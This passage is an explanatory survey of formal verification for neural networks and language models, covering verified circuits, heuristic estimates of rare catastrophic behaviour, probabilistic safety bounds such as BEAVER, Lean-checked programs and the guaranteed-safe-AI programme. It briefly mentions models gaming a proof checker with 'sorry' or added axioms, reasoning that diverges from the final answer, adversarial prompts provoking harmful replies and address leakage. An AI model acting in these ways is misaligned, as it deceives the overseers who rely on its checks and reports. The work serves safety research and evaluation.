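Researchers have also tried to fully understand how networks learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and more general group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a pack of cards. A simplified clock example shows how knowing the mechanism can shorten a proof.

Suppose a network stores each of the 12 hours on a clock as a point on a circle of radius 1. To add two hours, it adds their angles. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, and every other answer scores at most cos 30°, or about 0.866.

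If the stored points are slightly wrong, we can still prove all 144 additions correct by checking only the 12 points. Suppose each is within 0.03 of its correct position and the rest of the calculation is exact. Combining two points then changes any score by at most 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.03², or about 0.061. The right answer still scores at least 0.939, while the others score at most 0.927.

A trained network would probably also make errors when combining the points, and the proof would have to bound those too. The margin also shrinks as the clock gets larger. On a 100-hour clock, the best wrong answer scores only 0.002 below the right one, so the same proof would require much more accurate points.

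### Circuits that a verifier has checked

In the experiments with lists, an account of the mechanism helped produce a proof. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead use a verifier to check such an account.

They study circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is supposed to be responsible for some behaviour. To test one, researchers usually set all the other components to fixed values, such as zero or their average, which they call patching. If the output stays about the same on a sample of inputs, they call the circuit faithful. Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with two requirements that cover whole regions:

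- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most δ for every input within a set distance of the given images, while the other components keep their fixed values.
- **Patching robustness:** on each given image, the difference is at most δ for any values that the other components could take on inputs in the region.

They check the first requirement by joining the network to a copy of the circuit, feeding both the same input and using α,β-CROWN to determine whether the outputs can differ by more than δ. For the second, they give the network and the copy different inputs and use the network's activations as the values of the components missing from the copy.

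Researchers also want circuits to be small, but "minimal" can mean several things. Suppose six components feed a unit that outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. Component 1 computes x₂, components 2 and 3 each compute x₁, components 4 and 5 each compute whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and component 6 always outputs 0. The whole network outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
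|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The basic search starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, each only if the verifier confirms that the rest is still faithful. Here it would remove component 6 and then be unable to remove any other, although component 1 alone is enough. This happens because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding component 2 to component 1 does. Hadad and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, requiring both kinds of robustness prevents this, so the search always finds a subset-minimal circuit.

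They tested the method on image networks of the kind used in VNN-COMP. The components were single neurons for handwritten digits and image filters for the other three data sets. These are the results for input robustness:

| Data set | Robust circuits from sampling | Average size from sampling | Average size with verifier | Average time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
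| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

All the circuits found with the verifier were robust, because the search keeps only circuits that pass verification. The more informative results are that these circuits were only slightly larger than those found by sampling, and that most of the sampled circuits were not robust. However, sampling took less than a second.

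The verified circuits also provide only limited understanding, because they show which filters are sufficient near particular images but not what those filters compute. The verifier has to analyse the network together with the copy, so finding a circuit this way doesn't avoid the difficulty of verifying the network.

### Verifying a simpler stand-in

Researchers can also extract a simpler model from a network and verify that model. For a recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings, this might be a finite state machine. For a controller, it might be a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Standard verification tools can handle both.

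Suppose a recurrent network has learned to accept strings of the letters a and b that contain an even number of b's. We can build an automaton by asking the network about particular strings:

1. The network accepts the empty string and "a". It also treats them alike whatever letters we add, so we assign them to one state.
2. It rejects "b", so we add a second state.
3. It treats "bb" like the empty string, so a second b leads back to the first state.
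4. We compare the automaton with the network on more strings. If they disagree, we use the disagreement to correct the automaton.

It is easy to prove that this automaton accepts every string with an even number of b's. But suppose the network stores a single number, starting at 1, multiplies it by −0.9 for each b, and accepts the string if the result is above 0.1. After 20 b's the number is 0.12, and after 22 it is 0.098. The network therefore agrees with the automaton on all four million or so strings of up to 21 letters, but it rejects a string of 22 b's, so the theorem is false for the network.

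No algorithm can rule out such disagreements for every recurrent network with exact arithmetic. Such an algorithm could decide whether a network ever accepts a string, by comparing the network with an automaton that rejects everything, and the earlier argument from Post's correspondence problem shows that this is undecidable. Counterexamples are easier to transfer to the network, because if the automaton mishandles a string, we can run the network on the same string and see whether it does too.

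We can extract a decision tree from a neural network controller by recording what the network does in many situations and fitting a tree to the records. The tree may make mistakes that lead to situations missing from the records, so we run it, compute the network's output in those situations, and fit the tree again.

For example, a decision tree controlling a heater might test only whether the temperature is below 20 degrees. If so, the heater is on and the temperature rises by at most 1 degree before the next decision. Otherwise, the heater is off and the temperature falls by at most 1 degree. If the temperature starts between 19 and 21 degrees, it stays there, because it can rise only from below 20 and fall only from 20 or above.

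The same proof applies to the network only if we know how its decisions can differ from the tree's. If the network always heats below 19.8 degrees and never heats above 20.2, a similar argument shows that the temperature stays between 18.8 and 21.2. But we would have to verify the network to establish those two facts. We could instead let the tree control the heater, so that the proof applies directly. Like replacing a classifier with a smoothed version, this may reduce performance. Although the tree is easy to understand, using it doesn't help us understand the network.

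### Estimates in place of proofs

Because worst-case errors compound so quickly, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. They cite Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which proposes heuristic arguments for reasoning about mathematical quantities, including the behaviour of neural networks. A heuristic argument treats two quantities as independent unless there is a reason not to. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, suggests that an estimator could start by treating every part of a calculation as independent, then correct its estimate as it learns about dependencies.

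Suppose x, y and z are fair coin flips. The probability that x and y are both heads is 1/4, and so is the probability that x and z are both heads. If we presume that these events are independent, we estimate the probability of both as 1/16. Once we notice that both events require x to be heads, we correct the estimate to 1/8, which is exact.

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, wants to use such arguments to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, which may happen too rarely to appear in any test. Its post *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions are true at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately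 would take only a few million.

A proof based on those three probabilities alone could not put the probability of a catastrophe below one in a million, because the conditions might always occur together. If they did, the heuristic estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The center's later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that heuristic arguments can be wrong, but argues that whenever one fails, a more sophisticated argument would explain the failure.

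The center's main conjecture is that estimates based on a network's structure can always be at least as accurate as sampling, for about the same amount of computation. The estimator may use an explanation of the network that is at most roughly as long as the network itself. Because an explanation could just contain the answer, the center requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. Unlike the certificates that accompany some verifiers' proofs, the explanation need not be something that people can read or that the estimator can check is true.

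The center also hopes to build these explanations while the network trains, because if someone deliberately scrambled the finished weights, there might be no efficient way to recover the structure from them.

In 2025 the center reported algorithms that competed with sampling on several random problems, but had not yet published the details. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account for feed-forward networks with random weights. The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs are independent and normally distributed.

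Their method resembles bound propagation, but it carries statistics through the layers instead of upper and lower limits. These statistics, called cumulants, include averages, variances, covariances and higher-order quantities that measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more of them usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ in the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs to both ReLUs are then normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLUs therefore have the same average output, about 0.56, so the average of y is exactly 0. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.12.

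Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks with 256 units per layer:

- With two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same computation.
- With four hidden layers, they did about 10 to 100 times better.
- With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

The advantage was especially large for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

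These results concern random networks, which have no learned behaviour to explain. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest this may be because their guarantees don't hold for partly trained networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the center to improve the estimates, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

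### Short proofs and toy models

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. We turn the explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed limit on the network's performance, then measure how tight the limit is and how much computation it took. The test is attractive because it doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing. In the experiments with lists, it also distinguished knowing that the network copies numbers from knowing how it copies them.

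The length of a proof means little unless we also know how tight its bound is. For every network, there is a very short proof that accuracy is at least 0%. Even a short proof of a tight bound need not reflect understanding. Training with interval bounds can make a network so easy to verify near an image that the proof takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the proof doesn't explain how the network recognises the image. Someone may also correctly understand why a network works but lack a short proof because they can't show that numerous small errors cancel. Compact proofs are therefore better for comparing explanations of the same network than as a general measure of understanding.

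A more serious objection is that people know exact mechanisms only for toy models. The networks that find the largest number have one layer and no ReLUs, and even there the shortest proofs lost about a third or more of the accuracy. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* released networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as difficult test cases for full understanding. According to a summary by 4o4 AI, the largest one the center believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. *A Mike's-Eye View* likewise says that the center doesn't fully understand how to identify structure in a network and use it in an estimate in even one non-trivial case.

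Ordinary verifiers can currently handle image classifiers with millions of parameters without an account of how they work, but only for small changes to particular images. Proofs based on a mechanism can cover every input a network might receive, though so far only for tiny networks on tasks with an exact definition. A compact proof for a pedestrian detector would also need a precise description of the images the detector has to classify, which no account of its internals can supply.

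## Can a large language model be verified, or only what it produces?

Researchers have proved very little about the text that large language models write, even though these models have fixed weights and each step of their computation is as well defined as in the smaller networks that verifiers handle. Most proofs about transformers concern small classifiers or single components of larger models, and cover only slight changes to the input.

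### Proofs about transformers

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They proved that the classification stays the same when one word's embedding moves by at most a distance ε, and searched for the largest ε for which they could prove this. Their ten models had between one and six layers, and two of them were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers.

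Because of the embedding gap, such a proof covers a synonym only if its embedding happens to lie within ε of the original word's.

Kaulen and colleagues report that general verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and PyRAT also accept transformers, but the vision transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 parameters.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) applies verification to GPT-2 small, a model that generates text. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each proof covers a single head. The proof limits how much a small change in the head's inputs can change one measure of its output, such as how strongly the head directly favours one next word over another. Proving something about the model's actual choice of word would require combining the bounds for all the heads with bounds for everything between them.

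| Networks | Permitted inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | Each colour value may change by up to 1/255 | The image keeps its class |
| Review classifiers with up to six layers | One word's embedding may move by up to ε | The review keeps its label |
| Single attention heads of GPT-2 small | The numbers entering the head may change slightly | One measure of the head's output stays below a limit |

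### Why attention loosens the bounds

In an attention head, each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The head multiplies the current token's query by another token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

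In a ReLU network, the weighted sums multiply variable numbers only by fixed weights. A score multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose the query q and the key k are single numbers between −1 and 1. Two linear upper bounds on their product are

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k

When q is 1 and k is −1, the product is −1. The first bound gives 3 and the second gives −1, which is exact. When q is −1 and k is 1, the first is exact and the second gives 3. An earlier verifier always used the first. Liu and colleagues wrote the smaller of the two as

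(1 + q − k) − ReLU(2q − 2k)

Verifiers can already replace a ReLU with a line whose slope α is adjustable, so the methods for ReLU networks now work on products too. Using them on products made little difference for one-layer models, but it raised the largest provable ε by a factor of up to 3.6 for six-layer models, because these have more approximations to improve.

Linear bounds on a product are still loose. If a token attends to itself, its query q and key k may both equal x, so their product x² can't be negative. But a linear lower bound that holds for every q and k between −1 and 1 has to be at most −1 at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and therefore also at their midpoint (0, 0). So no such bound can prove more than x² ≥ −1.

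Softmax causes a different loss of precision. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds the weights separately gets a range from 8 to 12. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a way to avoid this loss. It proves that if we know only a range for each score, the output is highest when the tokens with the largest values have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest. For 20 tokens sorted by value, a verifier then has to try only about 20 cutoffs between the two groups, rather than 2²⁰ combinations of high and low scores. The paper also proves that score ranges alone can't give a tighter bound, and it tests the method on small image classifiers.

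Ataei concludes that the products in attention, rather than softmax, make it hard to verify. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can vary too.

Ataei's own method bounds the scores and the values together. Its error is roughly proportional to the square of the permitted change. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than linear bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

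### "Gives no harmful advice" has no formula

Even a perfect verifier for the largest models would need a condition to check the output against. A condition that rules out harmful advice is hard to write because harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do with it. A dose of medicine that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child. A list of chemicals that produce a poisonous gas when mixed can be a safety warning or instructions for making the gas.

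A rule that forbids certain words would reject a warning that contains them and accept harmful instructions that avoid them. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Researchers therefore choose an oracle, a program that reads a reply and returns "pass" or "fail". It may be a list of forbidden strings, a scanner for insecure code, or another neural network trained to recognise toxic text. Anything they prove is about the oracle's verdicts. If the oracle is a network, they also have to find out how reliable it is, as with the networks that serve as specifications for image classifiers.

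Narrower language tasks have the same problem. Kekatos and colleagues point out that fact-checking software routinely matches new claims with ones people have already checked, although nobody has formally defined when two claims count as the same.

### What the probability in a certificate refers to

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually samples one from these probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the probability that the reply to a fixed prompt is harmful according to an oracle.

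The simplest method is to sample replies. If 1,000 replies all pass, a standard calculation gives 99% confidence that the probability of harm is at most 0.53%. To lower this limit to one in a million, we would need about 5.3 million replies without a failure. If no harmful reply appears, sampling can't show that the probability is above zero.

Nazeri and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the model computes. Suppose the first token of a harmful reply has a probability of 0.02, and the second has a probability of 0.05 after the first. The probability that the model begins its reply with these two tokens is then exactly 0.001. If the oracle counts this beginning as harmful whatever follows, the probability of harm is at least 0.001. Adding the probabilities of other such beginnings raises this lower bound, which doesn't depend on luck in sampling. The researchers use patterns in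 the model's internal numbers to steer the search towards harmful replies. If the steering is poor, the search finds fewer of them, but the bound is still correct.

This method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues' tool, BEAVER, calculates both a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a reply passes. It explores the beginnings of replies in order of probability and keeps track of what it has not yet explored. For example, suppose the complete, passing replies it has found have a total probability of 0.70, and the failing replies have a total of 0.18. The replies that make up the remaining 0.12 could pass or fail, so the probability of passing lies between 0.70 and 0.82.

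They call a prompt risky if this probability is provably below 0.9, safe if it is provably at least 0.9, and open otherwise. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each task. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Secure code: risky, safe, open | Toxic text: risky, safe, open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103, 54, 143 | 54, 142, 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97, 57, 146 | 93, 74, 133 |
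| Llama-3.3-70B | 155, 25, 120 | 279, 1, 20 |

The models are far larger than any network in VNN-COMP. BEAVER can handle them because it only runs the model and doesn't need to bound what happens inside it. But each result covers only one exact prompt. Replies could have at most 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of beginnings to explore grows quickly with length. The prompts also combined requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the table doesn't describe ordinary use.

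To cover more than single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection. One task tested whether a model would reveal email addresses from a published set of company emails. They concluded with 95% confidence that for each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in the collection are risky. This result involves three different probabilities:

- The 95% refers to the random choice of 300 prompts.
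- The 42% is a share of the collection.
- A prompt counts as risky if the model's random choice of tokens reveals an address more than 10% of the time.

None of them is the probability that a user will see a leaked address, because that probability depends on what users ask. An attacker can also write a prompt unlike any in the collection.

Long conversations weaken such guarantees because small risks compound, as in Dijkstra's calculation for programs with many parts. *TRACE* (2026) gives a version of this calculation that doesn't assume the turns are independent. If every turn has at least a 0.5% probability of an unsafe reply, even when all the earlier turns were safe, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in 50 turns is at least 22%. A per-turn guarantee that ignores how the conversation develops therefore becomes useless as the conversation gets longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness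 for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to do better by grouping the states of a conversation into modes and bounding the risk within each mode and in the transitions between them.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

Checking a model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for checking its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues examined two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often contained draft code that passed the security check. For 22% of these drafts from one model and 49% from the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing the same check.

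If a program can check the answer itself, we don't need a guarantee about the model. We can ask the model to write a proof along with each program and reject the program if the proof fails. Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, makes this possible. Here is a program that returns the larger of two natural numbers, with a theorem and a proof:

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

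theorem larger_ok (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b := by
  unfold larger
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program. The next two state the theorem that, for all a and b, the result is at least a and at least b. The last two are instructions for building the proof by replacing `larger` with its definition, splitting on the two cases of the "if", and finishing each case with a built-in arithmetic procedure. Lean expands these instructions into a complete proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step.

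Suppose a model wrote `if a ≤ b then a else b` by mistake. For 3 and 5 this returns 3, which is less than 5, so the theorem is false and the kernel will reject every attempted proof. As with a verifier's certificates, it doesn't matter how the model found the proof. But the person running the check has to make sure the model hasn't added an axiom or used `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

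But suppose the model wrote `a + b` as the program. The sum of two natural numbers is at least as large as each of them, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts a proof of it, even though the program returns 8 for 3 and 5. Like the sorting tests that the empty list passed, the theorem leaves out part of what we meant. We also have to require that the result equals a or b, because only the intended program can satisfy both requirements.

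This matters more if the model also writes the theorem, because a person then has to read the theorem and its definitions, as Murray did. Reading them takes a few seconds for `larger`, but the specification of a web browser could be longer than anyone would want to read.

### How often models succeed

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between the languages, but part of the gap is probably due to how much of the proof the model has to write. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more explicit proof steps.

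*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) started from English descriptions and tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs in Lean. With one attempt at each, the best model wrote correct code for well over half of the tasks, a correct specification for about half, and a valid proof for fewer than 5%. Lean's kernel would reject the failed proofs, but no automatic check would catch the wrong specifications.

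Newer models would probably do much better on both benchmarks, since machine-written mathematics has advanced quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

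Mathematicians can accept a result with a Lean proof once they have confirmed that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. For results without a Lean proof, they have to read the whole argument. This difference matters for a release of this size because a model can write arguments much faster than people can referee them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets human requirements. They expect advanced AI to do most of the work of finding proofs, which people could check without trusting the AI.

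*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI decides once a minute whether to open the valve that fills a water tank.

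- **World model:** an open valve raises the water by at most 4 cm a minute, nothing else adds water, and the sensor that measures the level is wrong by at most 2 cm.
- **Safety specification:** the water never rises above 200 cm.
- **Verifier:** it has to prove that the system meets this specification under the world model.

The AI might be a large network that fills the tank when electricity is cheap, and it could be impossible to verify. We can instead add a simple rule that keeps the valve closed whenever the sensor reads more than 194 cm. When the reading is 194 cm or less, the true level is at most 196 cm, so it is at most 200 cm a minute later. When the reading is higher, the valve is closed and the water can't rise. A tank that starts at 200 cm or below therefore never exceeds 200 cm, whatever the network outputs.

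The guarantee can also be probabilistic. If the world model gives the valve at most a one-in-a-million chance of sticking open each day, the chance that it sticks open within a year is at most about 0.04%, and so is the chance that the tank overflows.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules. Even with complete rules, we could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. He expects that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of the world over short periods, and that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model.

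In the tank example, rain might get in through a damaged roof, or the sensor might freeze. The proof would still be valid, but the tank could overflow. A harmful molecule is a more serious threat. To prove that a new molecule designed by an AI will not harm anyone, we would need a world model that describes how the molecule acts in every human body, which nobody can write.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by promising a guarantee only relative to the world model. Supporters reply that a model can be cautious without being complete. For example, we don't have to predict the rain if we can put an upper limit on it. If at most 1 cm a minute can enter and the tank's overflow pipe removes at least 1 cm a minute, the original proof works again. Engineers similarly calculate the strength of bridges using the heaviest load they expect instead of the exact traffic. The system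 can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup when the predictions are wrong.

These replies are convincing for equipment, since its designers can make it easy to model and add margins where they are unsure. They help much less with the molecule, because a cautious model would have to allow for every effect we can't rule out, including serious harm, and the verifier could never approve anything. Dickson's objection therefore seems right about many of the most serious threats, but it doesn't show that the method is useless for tanks, power grids or industrial robots.

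### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of this idea is a programme run by the UK government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million and notes that very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI.

The original plan had separate technical areas. Technical Area 1 (TA1) covers the languages and tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Technical Area 2 (TA2) was to develop the machine learning that would use them. ARIA first paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for TA2. In 2025 ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered one organisation an £18 million grant to run all the TA2 research, with applications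 due by 1 October.

ARIA never awarded the grant and expanded TA1 instead. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published on 28 November, the programme's director said a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable than at the start, because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to "come online soon by default". In other words, AI companies would probably develop them anyway.

In 2026 davidad stopped leading the programme. Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist, is now its director and has published a second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA announced a shift towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and plans to turn the programme's tools into open infrastructure.

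The programme has so far produced mainly tools. It has not yet shown that an advanced AI can work in a complex physical setting under a quantitative guarantee, which is its hardest claim. The new applications, programs and chip designs, are sensible places to start because they already have formal descriptions, so much less depends on a model of the physical world. But for the same reason, success there would be little evidence for or against Dickson's objection.

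### Which behaviour a checker can cover

Checking the output works best when the output is a formal object, such as a proof, a program or a circuit. It can also work for some actions of an AI agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. A checker can examine each command before it runs and enforce a rule such as "delete nothing outside this folder", but not "delete nothing that the user will need later", because no formula defines what the user will need. If the agent sends an order to a supplier, a checker can confirm that the address is on an approved list and the price is below a limit, but not that the message is honest.

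Rejecting an output also has to be safe. When Lean rejects a proof, the mathematician loses only time. When a checker rejects a command to fill a tank, closing the valve keeps the tank from overflowing. But a car on a motorway can't do nothing when a checker rejects its next manoeuvre. It needs a backup manoeuvre, and someone has to show that the backup is safe in traffic.

Formal verification mostly can't cover open conversation. A checker could test each reply against an oracle, but a series of replies that all pass can still lead someone to stop taking a medicine they need. Some parts of a conversation can be made more formal. For factual answers, Kekatos and colleagues propose requiring that the justification follow logically from the evidence, so that a second program could check the inference. This would catch an answer that its sources don't support, but it wouldn't show that the sources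 are true or that the answer is good advice for the person who asked.
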